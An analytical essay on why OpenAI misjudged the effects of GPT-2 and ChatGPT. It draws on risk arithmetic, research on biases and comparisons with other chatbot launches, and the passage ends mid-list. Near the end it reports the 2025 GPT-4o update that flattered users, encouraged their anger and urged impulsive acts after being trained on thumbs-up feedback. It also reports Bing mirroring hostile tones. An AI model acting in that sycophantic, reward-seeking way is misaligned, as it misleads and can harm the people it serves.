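So nine months without an incident should have lowered a worried person's estimate from 5% to about 3%. Even that drop is too large, because the public didn't have the full model during those months, and there would also have been no incidents if withholding it had worked perfectly.

The same numbers cast some doubt on the reasons OpenAI gave for the final release in November, which included the absence of strong evidence of misuse. A fall in p from 5% to 3% raises the share of harm that withholding must prevent only modestly, from 20% to about 33%. By then, though, at least two comparable models were freely available, so the share that withholding could prevent had fallen almost to nothing. This was a much better reason to release GPT-2 than the lack of evidence of misuse.

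Most of the evidence that GPT-2 was fairly harmless came later. If we assume the same 40% chance in each nine-month period, the probability of danger would have fallen to about 0.4% by the time ChatGPT came out. The real figure should be somewhat higher, because OpenAI could see little of what people did with the published weights. But nobody had those three years of evidence in 2019, so it would be unfair to judge the decision by them.

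OpenAI's precaution can still be faulted for the reasoning behind it. A single quiet outcome can't refute an estimate of 5%, but we can ask what the estimate was based on. OpenAI published no estimate of p or r, and EFF called its list of dangers nothing like a rigorous risk assessment. Clark later accepted much of this criticism, writing that "strong claims demand strong evidence" and that OpenAI had done too few experiments to justify each misuse it named. The fair complaint about February 2019 is that OpenAI hadn't shown its reasoning, and this would be true even if the spammers had appeared.

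### Was the fear of GPT-2 a publicity stunt?

Some critics doubted that OpenAI was afraid at all. Clark later summed up their view of the release as "weird marketing for a trinket". (Sam Altman made a similar charge against Anthropic in 2026, over another withheld model.)

The critics' best evidence was the order in which people saw GPT-2. OpenAI emailed selected journalists in advance, under embargo, and let a few of them use the full model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher quoted in The Next Web, knew of no researchers who had seen the model, and he wrote that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up."

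The Next Web admitted that advance emails of this kind are normal, but it blamed the contents of this one. About half described GPT-2, and the other half discussed the ethics of releasing such models in general. OpenAI's representatives later said they were worried about text generators as a class, and that they hadn't known GPT-2 to be dangerous but hadn't been completely sure it was safe. Many headline writers combined the two halves into a story about a machine too dangerous to release. The Next Web thought OpenAI had manipulated the press, "whether intentional or not".

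OpenAI wanted press coverage, and Clark explained why on the day of the announcement. He compared the company to a lawn mower maker that knows its mower sometimes drips oil on the grass. Most manufacturers wouldn't begin their publicity with the leak, but OpenAI had deliberately begun with the risks, because journalists felt that the risks of AI got too little coverage. Clark hoped that a developer who raised them first would get a better discussion, which he called a hypothesis. According to The Next Web, it failed, since most of the argument that followed was about the media coverage.

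The same headlines publicized both the risks of AI and OpenAI itself, so the coverage can't show which kind of publicity the company wanted. Statements from the time don't settle it either. Askell told 80,000 Hours that OpenAI didn't feel comfortable releasing the model and was being honest about it, but a company engaged in a stunt would say the same.

OpenAI's actions after the headlines faded are more informative. It spent nine months on monitoring, partnerships and detection, then published results that made GPT-2 look less frightening, including the finding that the full model was barely more convincing than the smaller version released before it. A company that wanted only attention could have stopped in February, and had no reason to undermine its own story in November. Clark's essay is further evidence that OpenAI wanted more than attention. Though he has his own reputation to consider,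 he was working for a rival and listing his own mistakes when he described the release as an experiment by people who thought they might have found something important.

Most likely the fear was real and OpenAI also deliberately used it to get attention. OpenAI may also have handled the announcement badly. EFF suggested that it could at least have brought journalists together with outside experts. This would have taken little effort and made it much harder to believe that the announcement was a stunt.

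### Was the modesty about ChatGPT sincere?

ChatGPT raises the opposite suspicion, because OpenAI made its launch sound less important than it turned out to be. OpenAI may have expected little, but it had reasons to sound modest whatever it expected. A "low-key research preview" attracts less attention from regulators, directors and rivals than a product launch does.

The table compares how well each explanation fits the main facts about the launch.

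| What happened | If executives expected little | If they expected a lot and hid it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had far too little computing capacity | Likely | Unlikely |
| Staff mostly guessed 10,000 to 50,000 users | Likely | Possible, if executives kept their own forecasts quiet |
| OpenAI launched just before the holidays | Likely | Possible, if they feared a rival would launch first |
| Leaders told staff to treat the launch as low-key | Possible | Likely |
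| Executives didn't tell the outside directors | Likely | Likely |

The shortage of computing capacity is the most useful of these facts. It's easy for a company to speak modestly about a release, but it's hard to see why OpenAI would have accepted days of crashes and lost users just to hide that it expected a hit.

OpenAI's treatment of its board has attracted more attention but reveals less. It came up again in 2026, when Elon Musk took OpenAI to court for abandoning its non-profit mission. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Helen Toner repeated under oath that the board had learned of the launch from social media. According to the Daily Journal, she also said she "was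 used to" the board not being informed about things.

Neither witness was neutral. Zilis works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children, and Toner belonged to the board that dismissed Altman in 2023. But even if everything they said is true, it fits both explanations. And if Altman routinely withheld information from directors, as Toner's remark suggests, his silence about ChatGPT is not evidence that he thought it was special.

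Fear of provoking rivals probably doesn't explain the modest label, although the launch did provoke them. Mowshowitz called ChatGPT a "starting gun" for spending on AI. By December, once millions of people were using it, Altman was trying to keep the numbers quiet, but that shows what he wanted after ChatGPT had succeeded. Before the launch, a modest label could hardly have hidden a free public website from Google, and executives had no reason to try unless they expected the website to be popular.

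If the executives' modesty was tactical, they must have privately made much higher forecasts than their staff did, and there is little sign of that. Their modest wording was probably convenient, but it probably also reflected genuinely low expectations.

### Was it reasonable to plan for a small audience?

OpenAI's staff had good reason to expect a small response to ChatGPT, since other companies' chatbots had failed and their own testers had been lukewarm. But even when a forecast is sincere, planning around the most likely outcome can be careless if a much larger response is possible.

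Imagine that OpenAI had seen a 95% chance of 50,000 users and a 5% chance of 100 million. Its best single guess would be 50,000. The average, which is what matters for estimating total harm or benefit, would be

(0.95 × 50,000) + (0.05 × 100,000,000) ≈ 5 million

or about 100 times the best guess. The staff who dismissed a colleague's guess of a million users could have been right to think it unlikely and still wrong to ignore it.

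In 2019 OpenAI acted on a risk of GPT-2 misuse that it thought possible, without claiming it was probable, but in 2022 it planned for the ChatGPT audience it thought most likely. If it had also planned for a much larger audience that it thought unlikely, it might have arranged more computing capacity, briefed the board and warned schools.

None of that means OpenAI should have withheld ChatGPT. The company could limit the number of users or shut the service down, which made the launch a much safer bet than publishing weights. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time. By that standard ChatGPT was almost ideal, because its model differed only slightly from one that programmers could already use.

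But the number of users changed enormously, and OpenAI couldn't undo the effects on its competitors by switching off a server. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI called the launch a "Rorschach test" because people who expected sudden advances in AI thought it was bad for safety, while people who expected gradual progress thought it was a chance to learn. Mowshowitz objected that the launch's main effects would matter however smoothly the technology advanced: it increased spending on AI, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. His objection seems right, because a developer can believe in gradual progress and in learning from real use, and still ask before a launch whether it will start a race.

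### What records could settle the question of motive?

Most of the evidence about motive comes from interviews, and people tend to remember their own motives favorably. Documents from before each release would be better evidence. For GPT-2, the most useful would be the messages in which staff decided which journalists would see the model and why researchers would have to wait. If staff discussed investors and recruits more than misuse, the charge that this was a publicity stunt would look much stronger. Any internal estimate of how soon others could copy the model would show whether OpenAI had thought seriously about replication.

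For ChatGPT, the best test of whether OpenAI's modesty was sincere would be what it told investors, since it was raising money at the time. The modesty was tactical if OpenAI promised them millions of users in the same weeks that it was telling staff to expect a low-key preview, and sincere if its investor documents hardly mention the chatbot. Orders for computing capacity would also be useful evidence, because executives have to commit money to them.

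Some records of this kind have already come out in court. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Musk's three-week trial included testimony about emails, personal text messages and a private journal kept by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, but the case was about OpenAI's duties as a non-profit, so the outcome doesn't show what executives expected of ChatGPT. Any journal entries from the second half of November 2022, when the executives revived a chatbot they had shelved, would be better evidence of that than anything Brockman has said since.

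## Why did knowing the model not reveal its public effects?

Even if OpenAI's staff were sincere both times, their mistakes need explaining. They had used each model for months before the public saw it, and they described its abilities fairly accurately. Yet in 2019 they expected people to do more with GPT-2 than they seem to have done, and in 2022 they expected far too little of ChatGPT. A tendency to exaggerate could explain only the first error, and complacency only the second.

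Some of the people involved have offered explanations, and psychologists and sociologists have run experiments on similar mistakes. Most of these explanations concern insiders' assumptions about other people, which can be wrong however well the insiders know the model.

### Imagining an "evil OpenAI"

Clark thinks that he and his colleagues came up with their list of misuses by asking what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, which meant imagining an abuser with as much technical skill and money as they had. But few organisations resemble a leading AI company, and in his view even the technical parts of intelligence agencies don't. He now calls it a fallacy to predict what people around the world will do from what you and your peers could do.

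For example, the OpenAI employee who generated fake news about Theresa May while at an airport learned how convincing the model could be when an insider used it to imitate a propagandist. His experiment couldn't show whether a real propagandist would bother to use it.

OpenAI's staff may also have assumed that abusers would share their enthusiasm. Clark recalls that they "had all become obsessed by this technology". But a spammer who needs one person in ten thousand to click on a link can send everybody the same three sentences, so he gains little from a machine that can write a coherent page.

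Clark's diagnosis fits February 2019 better than the months that followed, because OpenAI soon learned from monitoring forums that many would-be abusers were nothing like its own staff. The diagnosis also doesn't apply well to governments, which can hire programmers, so OpenAI may not have overestimated them.

### Judging a model by the next one

Around the time OpenAI built GPT-2, its researchers were starting work on what they later called scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's size, training data or computing power and how well it predicts text. The GPT-2 paper compared four sizes of model, and the larger ones did better. GPT-2 set records on seven of eight tests, although OpenAI hadn't trained it specially for any of them. Clark says it felt as though they had "teleported some strange technology from the future".

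It's hard to look at the latest point on such a curve without thinking about where it leads. OpenAI's staff were thinking of future models that could do everything on their list, and they seem to have attributed some of that danger to the model they already had. This would explain why they listed the right dangers but expected them too soon.

A scaling law is little help with timing. Suppose a model's error falls by 15% each time the model grows tenfold (an invented figure). A model 100 times as large would then have about 72% of the original's error, because 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72. An engineer can use that prediction to decide whether the larger model is worth building, but nobody can use it to work out whether the model's emails will fool a pensioner, or what year fraudsters will start sending them. Clark compares the problem to a saying among traders, that the market can stay irrational longer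 than you can stay solvent. He thinks people who understand the technology can often foresee what will happen but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how badly.

In 2022, looking ahead to GPT-4 seems to have led OpenAI to underestimate ChatGPT. Greg Brockman later recalled that staff expected GPT-4 to cause the excitement. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, must have looked dated beside it. Most people outside OpenAI had never seen GPT-4, so they could compare ChatGPT only with weaker chatbots, if they had used any.

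A developer who knows what is coming may therefore overrate a model as a sign of where the technology is heading and underrate how much the public will like it. For 2022, this is an inference from one remark Brockman made a year after ChatGPT's launch, which he didn't offer as an explanation.

### Getting used to it

"We work on these models so much, we forget how surprising they can be," Sandhini Agarwal told Heaven. Psychologists call this habituation, which means people react less to something the more often they encounter it.

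OpenAI's history fits this rather well. In 2018 GPT-2 startled the company's staff. Four years later they had a far better model and were unimpressed. "None of us were like, 'This is really useful,'" Brockman told Forbes, in an interview that Willison quotes. The staff's excitement had faded as the models improved, so it was a poor guide to how other people would react. Clark has the opposite worry about GPT-2. He thinks that in 2019 he and his colleagues may have "reacted to its shininess and novelty". If he and Agarwal are both right, the staff overrated GPT-2 and underrated ChatGPT partly because of how new each model seemed to them.

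Habituation can't fully explain why OpenAI didn't foresee ChatGPT's popularity, because some people who weren't used to the model were also unimpressed. Most of the early testers didn't use it every day, though as friends and relatives of people at an AI company, they had perhaps heard more about language models than most people. Programmers outside OpenAI had also used GPT-3.5 for months without causing a sensation.

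### The curse of knowledge

Agarwal's remark resembles a bias that economists have measured in the laboratory. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989), Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber tested whether people can set aside what they know when they predict the judgment of someone who knows less.

The researchers first gave 51 business students reports on eight real but little-known companies, covering the years up to 1979, and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and had to guess the first group's average prediction. They earned money for every guess within 10% of that average. The actual earnings were useless for this task, so the best approach was to ignore them.

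Camerer and colleagues described a guess as a mixture of two numbers:

guess = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (the first group's average prediction)

A w of 0 means the person ignored the extra knowledge completely, and a w of 1 means they assumed everybody else had it too. Suppose a company earned $4.00 a share and the first group had predicted $3.00. Someone with a w of 0.4 would guess that the group had predicted $3.40.

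The informed students' guesses were biased towards the actual earnings. One of the reports suggests how this can happen. Diamond Shamrock earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980, and it mentioned in its report that buying another company had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents. That remark seems to give the answer away if you know that earnings then rose by about the same amount, but a reader who doesn't know could easily pass over it.

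Telling the students the right answer after each guess made no difference to the bias, but trading reduced it. Students in two markets of nine traded certificates whose value depended on the first group's prediction, and their later guesses were only about half as biased as those of students working alone. The less biased traders seem to have had a rough sense that they were less biased, and they made slightly more than their share of bids and offers. Another 31 students had never seen the 1980 earnings, so they had nothing to ignore, and their guesses about the first group showed no systematic bias.

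A better-known demonstration is in Elizabeth Newton's 1990 doctoral thesis at Stanford. She asked some students to tap the rhythm of famous songs, such as "Happy Birthday", on a table, and asked others to name the songs. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but they recognised only 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. Tappers hear the tune in their heads while they tap, and find it hard to imagine hearing only the knocks.

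Newton never published the study in a journal, and it became famous mainly through other people's books, so it should carry less weight than it usually gets. Some later work on the curse of knowledge has also found smaller effects. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, repeated an influential 2007 experiment about a girl called Vicki. She puts her violin in a blue box and leaves the room. Her sister moves the violin to a red box and rearranges the boxes so the red one stands where the blue one was. Participants estimate the chance that Vicki will look in the red box first. In the original study, people who knew the violin was in the red box said 34%, while people who knew only that it had moved said 23%.

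Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran seven versions of the experiment with about 3,000 people. In the largest, the gap was about 22% to 17%. Across all seven, they estimated the effect at 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original, and it was statistically significant in only two. They doubted that an effect so small would matter much in everyday life. Their results are a good reason to distrust the size of an effect that rests on one small experiment, but they don't refute Newton's or Camerer's findings, because the study didn't repeat either task.

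### From the laboratory to OpenAI

The curse of knowledge is an appealing explanation because it could have produced errors in both directions. In 2019 OpenAI's staff knew how to get convincing text out of GPT-2, and if they overestimated how many other people could do so, they would have expected too much misuse. They would have expected too little surprise at ChatGPT in 2022 if they overestimated how many people already knew what language models could do. Suppose ChatGPT's novelty seemed a 2 out of 10 to its makers and would seem a 9 to the public. If the makers gave their own view half the weight (w = 0.5), they would have guessed that the public would rate it 5.5.

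But the curse of knowledge can also predict the opposite. Camerer and colleagues discuss experts who choose goods for a less informed public, such as wine tasters and cinema owners who see films before they open. These experts should overprice good products, because they expect customers to notice quality that customers can't yet see. By that reasoning, anyone who knew how good ChatGPT was should have expected too many users. The theory predicts a low forecast only if OpenAI's staff were thinking mainly about the model's age and faults. Brockman's remarks, and John Schulman's worry that the model made things up, suggest that they were. Without such evidence, the theory could explain almost any mistake an expert makes.

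The experiments are also a poor guide to how large the bias was at OpenAI. Their participants were mostly students spending a few minutes or hours on an unfamiliar task, whereas OpenAI's staff had years of experience and a lot of money at stake. Camerer and colleagues didn't expect professionals to do much better, because earlier research had found that large rewards and long training help surprisingly little. Even if they were right, a modest bias in judging other people's surprise can't explain all of the error in the typical forecast for ChatGPT, which was too low by a factor of at least 20.

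People have similar trouble recalling what they used to think. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*, a review of this research, describes an experiment in which people estimated the likelihood of various results of President Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union. After learning what had happened, they remembered their estimates as more accurate than they had been. Most of the evidence about ChatGPT consists of recollections, so this hindsight bias affects it. If OpenAI's staff are typical, their real expectations may have been even lower than the ones they remember, though people telling a story about a surprise have a reason to exaggerate it. Readers who know how popular ChatGPT became will also find it hard to believe that nobody could foresee it.

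### What the tests left out

OpenAI's staff had objective tests as well as impressions, but the tests didn't show that anything important had changed. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks were not very different from those of earlier models. Liam Fedus said the team therefore didn't want to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance".

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The researchers who write it make the questions clear, put them in a form the model can handle and read the result, so the model in effect always has a skilled user. ChatGPT changed how well the model worked for unskilled users. Schulman said that it "more readily infers intent", and that people could get what they wanted by going back and forth with it. A test of single, well-written questions can hardly detect either improvement.

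GPT-2, by contrast, broke records on most of its tests but had little effect on the public. Anyone who had predicted public impact from benchmark gains would have ranked the two releases in the wrong order.

OpenAI did have some evidence about ease of use. The contractors preferred a small InstructGPT model to the full GPT-3, which was a strong sign that people value a model that understands what they want. But the contractors were judging answers to prompts that other people had already written, so nobody could tell from their preferences how many people who had never written a prompt would start doing so. Even Fedus described the effect of the conversational training as something the team found out later, saying that "as it turned out" it had "a big positive impact".

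### A history of failed chatbots

Fedus also had low expectations because earlier general-purpose chatbots had a poor record. In a post a year after the launch, which Business Insider reported, he gave Meta's Galactica as a recent example. Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and comparing a new case with one is usually good practice. Someone opening a restaurant, for example, should ask how many restaurants close within a year before considering how good the food is.

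Even a long run of failures doesn't justify ruling out success. A simple formula, known as Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance that the next attempt succeeds after s successes in n attempts:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

After 20 failures (an invented count) and no successes, this crude formula gives 1/22, or about 4.5%.

It was also unclear which past products to compare ChatGPT with. It was a chatbot, and chatbots had mostly failed, but it was also a free tool that let people with no training make things with AI. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion were also tools of this kind, and they had become very popular in 2022. Their success helped persuade OpenAI's executives to revive the chatbot, but it seems to have led few of the staff who guessed at the number of users to raise their guesses much.

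Galactica in particular was a misleading precedent. Meta had built it for scientists, who can't use a source that invents research. ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI offered it as an early experiment, and people forgave its mistakes. That label reflected OpenAI's low expectations and may have helped ChatGPT exceed them.

### Why ease of use matters more than capability

Clark thinks misuse arrived late because the technology first had to become much easier to use. He wrote that the annoying and disruptive uses of language models grew along with "dead simple interfaces" such as ChatGPT's. He sees the same pattern in computer-made images. Abuse of them increased after the release of This Person Does Not Exist, a website that showed realistic portraits of invented people, and later of simple programs for running Stable Diffusion.

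A rough calculation shows why ease of use can have such a large effect. The number of people who put a model to some use is

users = population × share who want that use × share who can operate the model

Take a billion people, and suppose that 1% of them want a certain use, which might be writing a cover letter or writing a fake review. That makes ten million people. If only 0.01% of people can operate the model, then

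1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 1,000

and if half of them can,

1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5,000,000

The model hasn't become any more capable, but it has 5,000 times as many users.

A figure as low as 0.01% is plausible for a model like GPT-2. A user had to find out that it existed, install it on a suitable computer, realise that it continued text rather than following instructions, and discard many bad results. If one person in ten gets past each of these four obstacles, one in 10,000 gets past them all. ChatGPT needed no installation and followed instructions, and it made the other two obstacles much smaller.

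Greater capability increases a model's public effects mainly by making more people want to use it, so it makes little difference while hardly anyone can. Even if GPT-2 had been so good that all one billion people wanted it, only 100,000 could have operated it, a fiftieth of the audience for the easy-to-use model.

The calculation assumes that people who want a particular use are no more likely than others to have the skill for it. That is often false, because someone who wants something badly enough will learn how to do it or pay someone who knows. Suppose the ten million include 2,000 professional fraudsters who would all hire a programmer if they had to. They would make up about two-thirds of the difficult model's 3,000 users. The easy model adds about five million casual users but no new fraudsters. OpenAI saw roughly what this reasoning predicts, which is that a simple interface increases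 homework help, cheap web pages and petty nuisance much more than the number of determined abusers, though it may also save those abusers time and money.

The history of GPT-3.5 is better evidence that ease of use matters than a comparison of GPT-2 with ChatGPT, because the underlying model stayed nearly the same. But OpenAI also trained the model for conversation, put it on a simple web page, charged nothing and, as Heaven points out, offered it to the general public for the first time. Because these changes came together, nobody can tell from one launch how much each mattered.

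OpenAI had made the general point itself in 2019, but in 2022 it had no estimate of how much a new design would raise the share of people who could use its model. When that share is close to zero, a forecaster can easily be wrong by a factor of 100 about the increase, and the forecast of users will be wrong by the same factor.

### Could anyone have predicted a hit?

Even people who understand a product and its audience perfectly may be unable to predict how popular it will become, because people copy one another. To measure this effect, researchers would have to rerun history several times and see whether the same products win. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did something similar in the Music Lab experiment, which they described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006).

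In one experiment, 14,341 visitors to a website, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download any they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to an independent group or to one of eight separate "worlds". The independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads were a fair measure of how much people liked each song without seeing other people's choices. Visitors in each world could also see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, so the eight worlds were separate runs from the same starting point.

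To measure a song's unpredictability, the researchers calculated its share of downloads in each world, then averaged the differences between its shares in every pair of worlds (28 pairs for eight worlds). If a song had 2% of the downloads in one world, 5% in a second and 11% in a third, the differences would be 3, 9 and 6 percentage points, and its unpredictability would be their average, 6 points. A song whose success depended only on its quality would score close to zero.

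Seeing other people's choices made success more unequal and less predictable. The most popular songs became more popular, but they were different songs in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs by number of downloads instead of in a random grid. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, which came 26th out of 48 in the independent group, first in one of the worlds and 40th in another.

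ChatGPT's users could also see one another's choices, in the screenshots that filled Twitter in the first days. Three months later, its makers still couldn't explain why it had spread so far. "Like, honestly, we don't understand," Jan Leike told Heaven. If the Music Lab result applies to ChatGPT, their confusion isn't surprising, because its spread may have depended partly on who happened to post what in the first week.

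The comparison with songs probably holds only in part. Each song competed with 47 others that were about as easy to get, while ChatGPT had hardly any comparable rivals at first. Choosing a song is also a matter of taste, whereas a chatbot that can fix a spreadsheet formula is useful whether or not anyone else uses it. And ChatGPT was still growing four years later, which is probably longer than luck and imitation alone could sustain a craze. It is easier to imagine ChatGPT getting little attention at launch and finding its audience more slowly, perhaps when GPT-4 came out, than to imagine it failing altogether.

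Unpredictability explains why a forecast might miss by a wide margin in either direction, but not why nearly all the guesses were too low. When a few products become enormous and most attract few users, a low guess is most likely to be right, so the staff whose highest bet was 100,000 users may each have bet sensibly. A pool like that records only one number from each person, so it can't show whether anyone thought a much larger audience was possible.

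### Did the ridicule of 2019 make OpenAI complacent?

Researchers mocked OpenAI for fearing GPT-2, and little misuse followed. That first mistake could have led to the second by making its staff reluctant, three years later, to expect anything dramatic, but this explanation may be too neat.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it controlled the model more tightly than it had ever controlled GPT-2, which doesn't fit the idea that ridicule over GPT-2 had made the company less cautious. It relaxed its rules only after watching what customers did. The rules may have become too relaxed, but experience with GPT-3 is a more likely reason than embarrassment about GPT-2.

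Clark and others who had faced the criticism had also left well before ChatGPT launched. If their departure made OpenAI less cautious, that was because different people were making the decisions, not because anyone had learned to be less afraid.

In 2019, critics objected to OpenAI's claims about danger, and nobody mocked the company for expecting too large an audience. Its largest error in 2022, though, was underestimating how many people would use ChatGPT. When Agarwal, Fedus, Schulman and Leike explained their thinking to Heaven, they mentioned GPT-3.5, InstructGPT and the failure of earlier chatbots, but not GPT-2.

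The backlash may have affected how OpenAI described ChatGPT, but there is little sign that it affected how many users the staff expected. A company accused of hype may choose its words more carefully, and Fedus's wish not to "oversell" ChatGPT could reflect that caution.

The table shows which of the two misjudgments each explanation can cover.

| Explanation | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | What it can explain |
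|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining abusers as skilled as OpenAI | Yes | No | Expecting too much misuse by amateurs |
| Thinking of the model's successors | Yes | Probably | Expecting GPT-2's effects too soon; finding GPT-3.5 dated |
| Habituation | No, the model was still new to staff | Yes | Forgetting how surprising the model would be |
| The curse of knowledge | Yes | Yes, if staff were thinking mainly of its faults | Overestimating what outsiders could do or already knew |
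| Reliance on benchmarks | Perhaps | Yes | Missing a change in usability |
| A reference class of failed chatbots | No | Yes | A low best guess, but not the dismissal of higher ones |
| Neglect of ease of use | Yes | Yes | Too many expected users of a difficult model, too few of an easy one |
| People copying one another | Little | Yes | The size of the miss, but not its direction |
| The backlash of 2019 | No, it came afterwards | Weakly | A modest tone, but not a low forecast |

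## Do other releases show the same errors?

GPT-2 and ChatGPT are two cases from one developer, OpenAI, and people remember them because their outcomes were surprising. They aren't enough to show that AI developers in general misjudge the public effects of their releases. Other releases are a better test if there is some evidence of what the developer expected, since a release can surprise users and investors even when its developer predicted its effects.

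### Galactica's good-faith audience

Meta released Galactica two weeks before ChatGPT came out and made a much bolder promise about it. On 15 November 2022, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief scientist, tweeted that anyone could type in some text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". MIT Technology Review's *Why Meta’s latest large language model only survived three days online* (2022) called that kind of promotion reckless, because nobody can rely on a language model to write the truth. By 17 November the team had paused the public demo and was offering the model only to researchers who asked for it, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022).

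LeCun blamed the users. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it," he tweeted. "Happy?" The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported that he also argued Galactica was a demonstration, not a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant in a car. This description was much more modest than the one he gave at the launch.

Ross Taylor, who worked on Galactica, gave a more self-critical account a year later, which Willison (2023) quotes. The team had eight people and was overstretched. It knew what critics might say and had put four warnings on the page about the model making things up. The team hoped to learn what scientific questions people would ask, but journalists asked the model about other subjects. Taylor said the team had made a "good faith" assumption about its audience and "lost situational awareness".

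If he is right, the people who built Galactica understood its main fault but misjudged how the public would react. LeCun made a different error in his tweet, overstating what the model could do. The warnings didn't protect Meta, but most users forgave the same fault in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched with much more modest claims.

### The chatbots that Google and Anthropic held back

Google had a chatbot called LaMDA before ChatGPT existed, but in 2022 let the public try it only in a limited app. By mid-December, employees were asking at a company meeting whether Google had fallen behind. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. Dean also conceded that ChatGPT "really strikes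 a need that people seem to have", 9to5Google (2022) reported. Google seems to have thought much more about how people would react to a chatbot's mistakes than about how many people would want one.

Google's leaders have since explained the delay in several ways. Speaking at Stanford, Brin (2025), in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, said that the company he co-founded had "messed up" by investing too little in the technology. He added that it was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Pichai has put more weight on quality. In October 2025 he said that the chatbot still had a lot of issues and that Google would probably have launched it a few months later, according to NDTV. In April 2026 he told a podcast that the internal version had been "a lot more toxic" and that Google may have had a higher bar for what it released, as PPC Land reported. (He also remembered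 ChatGPT launching in Thanksgiving week. It launched six days after Thanksgiving.)

Both explanations could be true, but they differ on whether Google misjudged the risk of releasing LaMDA. If LaMDA was too toxic to release, Google judged it correctly and a competitor released first. If Google held it back for fear of harmless, silly answers, it underestimated the public's tolerance for them. Brin's version is more embarrassing for Google, which is some reason to believe it.

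Google may have been right to fear releasing its own chatbot, even if ChatGPT's success showed that it was wrong about chatbots in general. OpenAI had far less reputation to lose, and Sandhini Agarwal noticed that people became less forgiving once companies attached the same kind of model to a search engine.

Anthropic had also built a chatbot, Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It began releasing Claude only once the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had shrunk. Dario Amodei feared that an earlier release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after Amodei decided to hold Claude back, and the race began anyway.

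This looks like a correct forecast of one of ChatGPT's largest effects by someone who knew roughly what OpenAI's staff knew. But Anthropic's public explanation dates from March 2023, when everyone could see the race, and it doesn't directly mention a race. Amodei's clearest statement came in February 2026, when he said on a podcast that Anthropic had worried about starting "an arms race", as NDTV reported. Because he knew by then what had happened, he may have remembered the reasoning as clearer than it was.

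The decision itself came before ChatGPT, so it should be better evidence than the explanations. Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" and said it had probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. That would be a large sacrifice to make for a forecast, but nobody at Anthropic could have known in the summer of 2022 how expensive waiting would be. If they expected as small an audience for a chatbot as OpenAI's staff did, they would have thought they were giving up very little.

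It's also unclear how much the delay achieved. Amodei thinks the world "probably" gained a few months, and he told Perrigo that the decision was "not totally clear-cut". Even those few months are doubtful, because withholding a model can't slow competitors down if they expect its release at any moment. If rumours about Anthropic's chatbot did make OpenAI hurry, Claude helped to start the race before Anthropic had released it.

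### When most users are happy

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023 as a better way to search the web. Its launch post suggested asking Bing to plan an anniversary trip or to check whether an Ikea loveseat would fit into a 2019 Honda Odyssey. Within days, some people were talking to it for two hours at a time. According to GeekWire, Kevin Roose of The New York Times wrote that his conversation with it had unsettled him so deeply that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

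Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, that people were using the chatbot for "social entertainment", which the company "didn't fully envision". Problems tended to start in conversations of 15 or more questions. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone, even when that tone was hostile or emotional. Microsoft soon limited conversations to six turns. Three months after the launch, it described learning from the preview as "critical to our success".

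Microsoft misjudged reach, meaning what people would use Bing for. A company that expects questions about loveseats has little reason to test a two-hour conversation about the chatbot's feelings.

The post also mentioned that 71% of users had given the AI-written answers a thumbs-up, and that most people would never run into the strange behaviour. Both claims may well be true, but the problem was in rare conversations, which an average rating barely reflects.

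OpenAI made a similar mistake on a much larger scale two years later. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is better evidence than most recollections about ChatGPT, because OpenAI published it a week after the update and described its own decisions in some detail. The company had expected "a fairly subtle update", so it hadn't told users in advance.

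The flattery came from the training, which used several reward signals to score the model's replies. For this update OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI's early view was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited flattery, although each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

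OpenAI then had three kinds of evidence about whether to release the update:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery.
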